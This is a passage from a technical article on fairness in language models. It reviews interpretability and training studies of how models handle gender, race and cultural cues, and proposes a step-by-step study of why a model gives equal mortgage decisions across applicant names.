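| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 100% | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 85% | 23% | 24% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 96% | 96% | 26% | 24% | 78% |

In Gemma and OLMo-2, one layer was enough for gender but not for race. The contrast was weaker in Llama. The comparison is somewhat uneven because gender had only two values in this study and race had at least four, so a crude push away from the original value is more likely to produce the intended gender than the intended race.

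These experiments show where one can control the gender that a model generates when the prompt doesn't specify it, but the prompts in a counterfactual pair already do. In a second experiment, which is closer to a decision about a person, Ahsan and colleagues asked a model whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression, and used patches to set the patient's gender or race. In one example, the answer for the male version reported no direct indication of risk, while the answer for the female version listed her anxiety and her eviction as signs of risk. Unlike a swap, a patch doesn't reword the notes, although a large patch can disrupt the model in other ways.

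### Race cues in many neurons

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, examined race and ethnicity in more detail. They treated the output of a perceptron as a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a fixed vector that neuron $j$ adds to the hidden state and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the neuron is active on input $x$. They trained a probe to recognise which group a text was about. Then they searched the last four layers of three open models for neurons whose $v_j$ pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and kept those that promoted words clearly connected with the group.

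Different neurons corresponded to different associations. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron promoted "China" and "Beijing", while another promoted surnames such as Huang and Wang. Clinical notes that stated a patient's race led to only some of the same neurons as notes that just mentioned a language or country. Some associations reflect the data. In the notes that didn't state race, the probe for White patients pointed to words such as "Russian" and "Moscow" because Russian was the language mentioned most often for those patients.

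Hu and colleagues then had the models infer a patient's race from these indirect cues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To test whether the neurons caused such mistakes, the researchers made their activations strongly negative, multiplying positive ones by −5 and negative ones by 5. When they did this to the neurons found from explicit mentions of race, all three models stopped giving the original wrong label. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 100% of these mistakes, Llama about 80% and Mistral-7B 75%. Changing the neurons found from indirect cues had less effect, and some of the original errors remained.

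From this, Hu and colleagues conclude that race is spread over many units and that changing a few of them can't fully control a model's bias. The partial failure with indirect cues fits this conclusion. With explicit cues, the intervention corrected most of the mistakes, but this doesn't show that the neurons it changed had caused them. Those neurons promote words such as "Asian", which was also one of the three permitted answers, so making their activations negative discourages that answer whatever led the model to it. In Llama, their average activation on the mistaken cases was already −0.59, so they were already discouraging "Asian", and the intervention made this effect about five times as strong.

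An attribute that many components represent may still be simple to remove. In their hiring study, Karvonen and Marks needed only one direction for race and one for gender in each layer, but they applied the edit in every layer and at every token. A model that suppresses race without such an edit might also have to do so in several places, or at the final token after the information has come together there. It might need to suppress gender in only one place. This is a guess, since neither Ahsan and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues looked for suppression.

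### Why culture is harder to swap

Culture appears in names, language, places, food, holidays and customs, often all at once. In a request for wedding planning advice, changing the name from Priya to Emily leaves the ceremony, the menu and the parents' role unchanged. The model may then respond to those details and give the name little weight. Changing all the details, as Lohia does with connected words, makes the prompt consistent, but the two requests become less alike with each change.

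Even measuring whether a model has adapted to a culture is difficult. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed sentences and wrote stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations. From the stories and articles, the researchers extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, coq au vin and the abacus. A language model then rated how relevant each marker was to the context of each language, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each text they calculated

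$$A = r_{\text{own}} - \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the average relevance to the context of the language the text was in, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the averages for the other two. The result was positive for every language and type of text, with means from 2.4 to 4.8, so the models seemed to adapt their writing to the culture.

Much of the difference between languages turned out to depend on wording and names. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which language a marker came from:

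| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Masking names such as Beijing and the Quartier Latin probably removes some real cultural content too, since a story set in either place is arguably more Chinese or French. The 55.8% that remains after masking is also well above guessing. Only 6.6% of the stories and articles contained any markers, so the result applies to a small part of what the models wrote.

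The same audit suggests that gender swaps need more care in French than in English or Chinese. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a story's text whether the main character was male or female, then deleted names and gender words. The classifier's AUROC (0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English and from 0.994 to 0.674 in Chinese. In French it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because French adjectives and participles often agree with a person's gender. A researcher who changes the name and pronouns in a French prompt but misses the adjective and participle endings leaves cues to both genders in the text. The language model might then give the same answer to both prompts because it relied on the unchanged endings.

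Equal answers across cultures can also come from missing knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups, and found that models can perform well in many languages but have much weaker cultural knowledge. A model that lacks information about a custom will give the same advice whether or not the prompt mentions it. Failure to recognise an attribute is therefore a more plausible explanation for invariance to culture than for invariance to gender.

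### The objection to swapping social categories

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the idea of changing someone's race or sex while keeping everything else the same. They argue that race, for example, consists partly of the things that such a test holds fixed, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If researchers hold all of this constant, they remove most of what makes race matter and no longer measure its effect. If they let some of it vary, they have to choose which parts, and that choice already depends on a view about what fair treatment requires.

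The objection applies most clearly to Kusner's definition, which compares a person with the same person in another group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) describe a practical version of this problem in medicine in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* Changing a patient's demographic group, they point out, may also change their anatomy, physiology and other diseases. A prediction can then depend on which of these the researcher keeps unchanged.

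A defender of audits can reply that testing a language model requires changing only a word, not a person's race, and Garg and colleagues point out that exchanging a word is well defined. If replacing Emily with Lakisha turns an approval into a denial more often than a harmless rewording does, the lender has a problem regardless of how the philosophical question is settled.

This reply works better for finding discrimination than for ruling it out. One cue that changes decisions is enough to show that a model treats some people unfairly, but a cue that changes nothing shows only that this cue had no effect. Someone who called Llama-3.1-8B "race-blind" because its mortgage decisions were stable when only the name changed would make the mistake that Kohler-Hausmann and Hu warn about. Research on mechanisms can avoid this mistake by describing how the network processes a particular cue, without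 claiming to explain how it processes race.

### When groups should get different answers

Giving everyone the same answer is sometimes wrong. If a man and a woman, both aged 60, ask which cancer screenings to consider, a good answer to the woman will normally include breast screening, and a good answer to the man may discuss prostate screening. A model that gave both the same list would be counterfactually invariant but give at least one of them bad advice.

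*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that models need to recognise when groups differ in a relevant way. Its benchmark includes both questions where a difference between groups justifies different treatment and questions that call for equal treatment. A model that never distinguishes between groups can do well on the second kind but not on the first. If half the pairs in a test call for different answers, a model with a flip rate of zero gets that half wrong.

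Other cases are harder to classify. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men, and more often in Black adults. A model that rates a female patient as higher risk may be using that fact reasonably, or it may be repeating doctors' habit of overdiagnosing women and underdiagnosing men. Activation patching can show that gender changed the assessment, but it can't show whether the change was justified.

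### Training a model to tell the cases apart

Demir and colleagues, whose definition of counterfactual invariance covers free text, tried to train a model to be invariant only where it should be. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male), and labelled each pair invariant, dependent or agnostic. Invariant pairs should get the same response, dependent pairs require the demographic information, and either approach is acceptable for agnostic pairs. Domain experts helped develop the labelling policy, but the researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on moral judgements that others could dispute.

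They first tested how ordinary reinforcement learning affects invariance. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They used GRPO, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a woman gets a worse response than a man who asks the same thing. The reward model also tended to score identical responses higher when the prompt described a White person or a man. This bonus cancels out if it is the same for every response to a prompt. But if the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a direct list higher for another, GRPO will train the model to write differently for the two groups.

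Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,000 prompts in conversations that never mentioned people. This model treated the groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on invariant pairs. Ordinary GRPO made the responses more helpful but widened the differences between groups. Of the five training methods they compared, it led to the largest gap on the yes-or-no decisions in DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on the difference-awareness questions that call for equal treatment. Other language models, acting as judges, also gave it the lowest scores for keeping its advice, tone and assumptions about people's abilities consistent, and for avoiding irrelevant comments about their group.

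Their remedy adds a penalty when the two sides of a pair earn different rewards. The simplest penalty is half the squared difference between the average rewards, but reward models don't score different prompts on a common scale. The better version scores both sets of responses under the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

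Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's responses to them, and $r$ is the reward. The function $\tau$ rewrites a response to refer to the other group, for example by changing "he" to "she", and changes nothing else. The first term measures whether the man's responses would have been as good for the woman as her own, and the second measures the reverse.

Suppose that under the woman's prompt, her responses have an average reward of 10 and the man's rewritten responses average 8. Under the man's prompt, both sets average 9. The penalty is then $\frac{1}{2} \times 2^2 = 2$. If the reward model gave three extra points to every response under the man's prompt, both averages there would rise to 12 and the penalty would stay at 2. The simpler version would count the three points as a difference in treatment.

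The judges gave the highest scores to the model trained with this penalty, which kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Its remaining failures were mostly irrelevant comments or disclaimers about the person's group, rather than different advice. However, the methods only slowed the growth of the differences, and the starting model remained more even-handed than the trained models. When Demir and colleagues trained on all three kinds of pair but applied the penalty only to invariant ones, the quality of responses to dependent pairs held up.

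Another method trained the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts. It did well on forced-choice tests but much worse in free text, where the two responses began alike and then drifted apart. So a model can learn to choose the same option for two people and still write them different advice.

The penalty might have equalized rewards by weakening the model's attention to the attribute or by training later layers to cancel the attribute's effect, and equal rewards don't show which happened.

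### Removing demographic information

A more drastic approach is to erase the attribute from the model's internal representation, so that no probe could recover it. Parikh and colleagues argue that this can create new bias when base rates differ, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group than in another. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, a classifier that uses only this representation must satisfy demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), which has a cost:

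$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the true rates of the outcome in the two groups, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares of wrong predictions. If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the symptoms would allow a perfect diagnosis.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with classifiers instead of language models. For the main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The results for a Dutch census dataset were as follows:

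| Representation | AUROC of the predictions | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Same distribution in every group | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Same distribution among people with the same outcome | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Removing the group information nearly equalised the predictions but made them less accurate and made the errors much more unequal. The third row shows a milder constraint, which allows the representation to differ between groups only as much as their outcomes do. This constraint reduced the gap in error rates with almost no loss of accuracy.

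With the strict constraint, the gap in error rates grew in four of the five tabular datasets but shrank in the fifth and in both X-ray tasks. In the X-ray tasks, a probe could still partly recover the group, so the group information had not been fully removed.

Parikh and colleagues distinguish this kind of erasure from counterfactual invariance. The hidden states of a counterfactually invariant model may contain information about the group because they contain information about income, which correlates with group membership. Changing the model until no probe can recover the group could therefore make its decisions worse.

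### Registering an attribute that only sometimes matters

A model that gives men and women different screening advice but the same mortgage decision puts a constraint on the possible mechanisms. Let $g$ be what the model represents about the person's group and $b$ the push that this could give to the answer. For a question $q$, the margin between two possible answers is roughly

$$M = c + r(q)\, b\, g$$

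where $c$ is the effect of everything else in the prompt and $r(q)$ is the share of the push that gets through. The model needs $r(q)$ to be close to 1 for the screening question and close to 0 for the mortgage. If it gave little attention to gender in every prompt, and gender had no other strong route to the answer, $r(q)$ would be small for both questions, and the screening advice would be wrong. Uniformly low attention therefore can't explain selective invariance.

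Two other mechanisms can explain how a model uses gender only when it is relevant. In a task-dependent version of the low-attention view, attention heads copy gender information to the answer only when the question makes it relevant. With suppression, the heads copy it every time, and later layers cancel it when it's irrelevant.

The order of the prompt also limits where the model can adjust its use of gender to the question. If the description of the person comes before the question, the hidden states for "she" or for a name are the same whichever question follows, because a token has access only to earlier text. Any adjustment has to happen later, at the tokens of the question or the answer. If the question comes first, the model could process the same words differently from the start.

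Some evidence suggests that models register gender but leave it out of their answers. In the two Llama models that Yang and colleagues tested, swapping a patient's gender usually changed the answer to whether the patient was male, but it affected medical advice no more than paraphrasing did. This argument is harder to extend to race when a name is the only cue, and harder still to extend to culture. In those cases, a model may give equal answers because it never inferred the attribute, so researchers would first have to show that it can use the same cue when a question calls for it.

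## How to test the explanations against each other

Most single tests, such as blocking attention to the name, give results that fit several explanations. A series of tests can tell the explanations apart, because any two of them predict different results on at least one test. The study proposed here combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run all of its steps on one counterfactually fair model.

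It uses a mortgage prompt that asks for A (approve) or B (deny). The quantity to watch is the gap between the margins of the two prompts in a pair,

$$G = M(x') - M(x)$$

where $M$ is the margin in favour of approval. In an invariant pair, $G$ is close to zero, and most of the tests check whether an intervention makes it grow.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, suppression means that a later part of the model responds to the name's signal and removes it. Cancelling paths are two parts that read the name separately and push the margin in opposite directions. A † marks a prediction that another explanation shares in the same column.

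| Explanation | Answer without reasoning | Name's contribution through the heads | Block only the direct link | Raise attention to the name | Swap the name, hold later parts fixed | Use a realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention | No gap† | Small, because the weights are small | No gap† | Gap† | No gap† | No gap† |
| Suppression | No gap† | Large, then offset† | No gap† | No gap† | Gap† | No gap† |
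| Cancelling paths | No gap† | Large, then offset† | Gap, if only one path is direct | Gap† | Gap† | No gap† |
| Non-recognition | No gap† | Small, because the values match | No gap† | No gap† | No gap† | No gap† |
| Correction in reasoning | Gap | Large, not offset | Gap shrinks | Gap grows | Gap† | No gap if the model reasons† |
| Artefact of the test | No gap† | Depends on the cause | No gap† | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Gap |

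For correction in reasoning, the four middle columns describe a model that must answer without reasoning first. The artefact explanation has no fixed prediction in three columns because easy decisions and the model recognising the test would hide the effect in different ways.

The low-attention and non-recognition explanations match in four of the six columns. They differ in what the heads would copy from the two names, and so in what would happen when attention rises.

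### Step 1: Establish the invariance

The two names in each pair should have the same number of tokens, so that the text after them occupies the same positions in both prompts. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) matched their prompts this way in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* to study how models handle code with misleading comments. Many of the applicants should also be close to the approval threshold, where a small effect can change the decision.

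Researchers would measure how much each name swap changes the model's answer, compare that with the effect of an equally large paraphrase, and use an equivalence test to rule out a difference large enough to matter. They would then lower the credit score to check that the model isn't giving everyone the same answer.

The model should also be able to use the name when a question calls for it. Shan and Mueller apply this standard to internal features, which should affect the output in tasks where they are relevant and have no effect where they are irrelevant. When they asked models to match names with one of four racial groups, Gemma-2-9B was right 94.9% of the time and Gemma-2-2B only 61.8%. Failure to recognize a name's racial association is therefore a more serious possibility for the smaller model.

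Researchers should do all of this twice, with and without written reasoning, because correction in reasoning predicts a gap only without it.

### Step 2: Measure what the heads copy from the name

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, combine attention weights and values in a formula that one can adapt to names. If a head gives both names the same weight $m$, its direct contribution to the gap is at most

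$$\frac{m\,\lVert W\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between what the head reads at the two names, and the matrix $W$ maps this difference to what the head would copy at full weight. The vector $w$ is the direction in the final hidden state that raises the margin, and $\rho$ is the size of that hidden state, which the last normalisation divides out.

The contributions of all heads should be added up, because checking only the few largest can miss a large combined effect from the rest. Gao and Gao studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn from examples in a prompt to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 of the heads that look up the right label lowered the margin by 0.74, although disabling any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. Similarly, if 100 heads each added 0.01 to the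 gap between two applicants, each head would look negligible, but together they would add 1.

Large contributions in some heads would rule out both low attention and non-recognition. Small contributions would be less conclusive because the formula omits what later layers do with the copied information. In Qwen3-4B, the 20 heads carried about 60% of the effect of changing an example, but most of it reached the answer through later heads and perceptrons.

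### Step 3: Block attention to the name

*Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that irrelevant images distract, blocks attention to those images from three sets of tokens, each larger than the last. For a loan application, the equivalent sets would be:

- the final token alone, which cuts only the direct link to the name
- all the tokens of the question and the answer instructions
- every token after the name

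Blocking the largest set in every layer stops all information about the name from reaching the rest of the network. The gap must then be zero in any transformer, so this only checks that the code works. The evidence comes from blocking the smaller sets. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last token's attention to the subject of a sentence, in the middle and upper layers, cut the probability of the predicted fact by up to 60%, so the method can detect a direct route when there is one.

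For the indirect routes, researchers need to know which tokens pass the information on. Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for these tokens with activation patching in models with 28 or 32 layers. The changed word had its largest effect around layer 2, a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 to 11, and the final token around layers 23 to 26. Half of the runs had no more than one important intermediate token. In a loan application, researchers could find the intermediate tokens by asking the model which group the name suggests, then block their links to the name in the mortgage prompt. The model might use different tokens for the two questions, so it would be sensible to try neighbouring tokens too.

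If a gap appears when only the direct link is blocked, that would suggest that a direct path and an indirect path normally cancel each other out. It would also be evidence against low attention and non-recognition, since neither explanation involves an indirect effect that blocking the direct link could reveal. If no gap appears, several explanations remain possible.

### Step 4: Raise attention to the name

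This step is decisive for the low-attention view, which implies that the name would matter if the heads attended to it as much as they attend to a relevant fact. Suppose a head gives the name a share $\psi$ of its attention and the credit score a share $t$. Adding

$$B = \log\frac{t\,(1-\psi)}{\psi\,(1-t)}$$

to the name's attention score before the softmax raises its share to exactly $t$. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, used the simpler $\log(t/\psi)$ to make models follow instructions more closely, which falls a little short. For $\psi = 0.01$ and $t = 0.20$, it gives a share of about 0.17.

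Raising one share lowers all the others, so in this example the credit score's share would fall from 0.20 to about 0.16. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by multiplying a token's value vector instead, which leaves what the head copies from every other token unchanged. Multiplying the name's value vector by 20 would increase its contribution as much as raising its share from 0.01 to 0.20. If a gap appears with both methods, reduced attention to the credit details can't be the reason.

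In this invented example, one head gives the name an attention weight of 0.01 and the credit score a weight of 0.20. At full weight, one name would raise the margin by 2 and the other would lower it by 2, so the head now contributes $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ to the gap. Raising the name's weight to 0.20 should increase that contribution to $0.20 \times 4 = 0.80$. As a control, the researchers add a favourite colour to the application, swap blue for green, and raise attention to that word in the same way.

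| Invented result | Gap for names | Gap for colours | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.05 | The low weight was keeping the name from mattering |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | Something after this head blocks the name |
| C | 0.75 | 0.70 | The intervention makes the model sensitive to irrelevant words in general |

Result B would show that low attention is not a complete explanation. The two names have different values, and the head now copies them with a high weight, so something downstream must also block the attribute. This inference depends on step 2, because if the two names had the same values, no gap could appear at any attention weight.

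Result A supports the low-attention view but doesn't prove it, since suppression might fail only against a strong signal, as with steering. If the low-attention view is right, the gap should grow from the first small increase as researchers gradually raise the attention weight.

Very large increases are unlikely to be informative. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that an extreme target made the output incoherent. Gao and Gao got a higher margin when they multiplied the output of three heads by two or four, but multiplying by eight broke the model.

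### Step 5: Patch the name layer by layer

Researchers patch the hidden state at the name's position, replacing it with the one from the other prompt, at one layer at a time. Patching before the first layer is the same as swapping the name, and patching after the last layer does nothing, so in an invariant pair neither changes the margin. If patching at a layer in between does change the margin, that means the information other positions read from the name before that layer and the information they read after it have opposite effects, as in cancelling paths.

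Researchers should report changes in the margin itself rather than shares of the total effect, because the total effect is close to zero here. Abdelsalam and colleagues leave out pairs whose original outputs differ by less than 0.10 logits in their main robustness check. This filter would discard nearly all the data from a counterfactually fair model.

If the margin never changes, the information may be absent, unused or suppressed. Researchers can then swap the name while holding later heads or perceptrons at the values they had with the original name. Gao and Gao used this method on their labelling task. In one experiment, holding the last perceptrons fixed made an effect larger, which showed that they normally reduce it. In a loan decision, if a gap appeared only when certain parts were held fixed, that would show those parts had been removing it. It would also rule out low attention and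 non-recognition as explanations.

Backup components can hide the result here too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them to an OR gate, whose output stays on as long as either input is on. Researchers would therefore hold all the candidate components fixed together, then release them one at a time. Any component whose release closes the gap can suppress the name by itself.

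### Step 6: Change the cue, the context and the reasoning

The earlier steps explain only one kind of prompt, so researchers would repeat them with a college or neighbourhood in place of the name, with the details a real lender would include, and with written reasoning. If a gap appears in the realistic version, the internal measurements could show what changed. Higher weights on the name would suggest that the added context drew attention to it. An unchanged signal that meets less opposition later on would suggest that suppression had failed.

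One can test the role of written reasoning by giving the model the reasoning it wrote for the other applicant, after changing any names in it. If the decision follows the text regardless of the name in the application, the name has little direct influence on the final answer. If the decisions for the two names differ even with the same text, the reasoning hasn't fully corrected for the name.

### Controls

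Besides the favourite colour, the study needs a control that swaps two names from the same group. Gao and Gao used a similar control when they replaced example sentences. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, while replacing it with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08.

An intervention on chosen heads should be compared with the same intervention on equally many random heads from the same layers. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, using a model that guesses occupations from photographs of people. Disabling four chosen heads reduced their measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362, while disabling random sets of four left it at 0.381 on average across ten draws. Disabling the three heads chosen for age reduced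 the age bias measure by only 0.002. Steering vectors should similarly be compared with random vectors of equal length.

The researchers should also choose heads and directions on one set of applications and test them on another, with templates they haven't used before, because the results can depend heavily on the templates. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for the components behind four simple tasks and varied the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts. Across 136 pairs of variants, the components found on each variant also explained the model's behaviour on the other in only 43 pairs.

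Testing a second model would show whether the result is more general. Gao and Gao found that three models used the same overall method to look up labels, but with different heads, so researchers replicating the result should expect the same kind of mechanism but not the same locations.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

These tests should end in a claim about a circuit, a set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. Researchers judge a circuit by whether it is faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. A complete circuit includes everything important, so removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. A minimal circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

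Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measure faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of two answers, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. If these give 3, 2.5 and 0.5, then $f = 2/2.5 = 0.8$. To take minimality into account, they calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. *Query Circuits* (2025) tests the opposite case by keeping everything except the circuit, which should leave the model unable to do the task.

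Reproducing the model's equal answers across names is too weak a test of a circuit, because a network with every component disabled also treats all names alike. The circuit should also have to reproduce the model's response to credit scores while still treating names equally. Removing only the part that supposedly suppresses the name should then make the answers differ between names without making the model ignore credit scores.

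The score also depends on what replaces the disabled components. When Gao and Gao used average values from ordinary text, the heads they had identified did no better than random ones. With values from closely matched prompts, 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, while random heads kept little or none.

Other choices can change the conclusion itself. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) analysed one task in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule converted each circuit into a statement of how many components the behaviour involved and whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of these circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Even among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27% differed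 in their layers.

Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's words. Mahale's circuits had little in common in what they did, perhaps because Mahale varied the method of analysis, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept it the same and varied the words. In either case, a claim that the model suppresses names in layer 30 should hold up under several reasonable settings.

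A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with questions about which object was in which box, they found one circuit that was faithful to both tasks, although the circuit for each task alone failed on the other. Similarly, a model could ignore the name in some pairs of mortgage applications and suppress the name's effect in others. Analysing approved, denied and borderline applicants separately would make such a mixture easier to notice.

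Repeating the analysis should help. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a common shortcut for scoring connections often produces more noise than signal, and that new samples of the data can lead to circuits with little overlap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries in a competition based on MIB got good results by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

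### Validation on models with a known mechanism

Researchers could check the whole procedure on models that they have made fair in a known way. They would start with a small model that uses names in loan decisions and make three kinds of fair version:

- Masked attention. Every later token can give the name a weight of at most 0.01, in every head. The name's own hidden states stay as they were, so the values still differ. The length of the value vectors needs a limit too, because Pruthi and colleagues found that a model can lengthen them to compensate for low weights.
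- Erased representation. Training removes the difference between the groups from the name's hidden states in an early layer, so the heads have nothing to copy that distinguishes them.
- Penalised output. Training penalises any gap between the two answers.

A penalty on the output doesn't determine which mechanism the model learns. Researchers could install suppression by freezing the biased model and training only an added component in a late layer to subtract the name's effect. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use a more general method. They train small transformers to follow a chosen causal diagram internally and prevent components outside it from affecting the output.

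People who don't know which version they have would then apply steps 2 to 5 and name the mechanism. Raising attention should open a gap in the masked version but not in the other two. Holding the added component fixed should open a gap only in the version where the researchers installed suppression.

Validation results are mixed. Mueller and colleagues tested methods on a model with a known circuit for working out who received an object. They scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44, but patching each connection exactly scored 0.28. They suggest that exact patching had too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together.

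Bayat Makou and colleagues had more success with a simpler question. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct tests confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the researchers' analysis detected the difference in all six. None of these models makes decisions about people, so we don't yet know whether the same methods can identify a fairness mechanism.

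Installed mechanisms may also be tidier than ones that develop in ordinary training. Some of the validation models should therefore have two suppressing components that can replace each other, or a name effect spread over many heads, because the tests are most likely to give the wrong answer in these cases.
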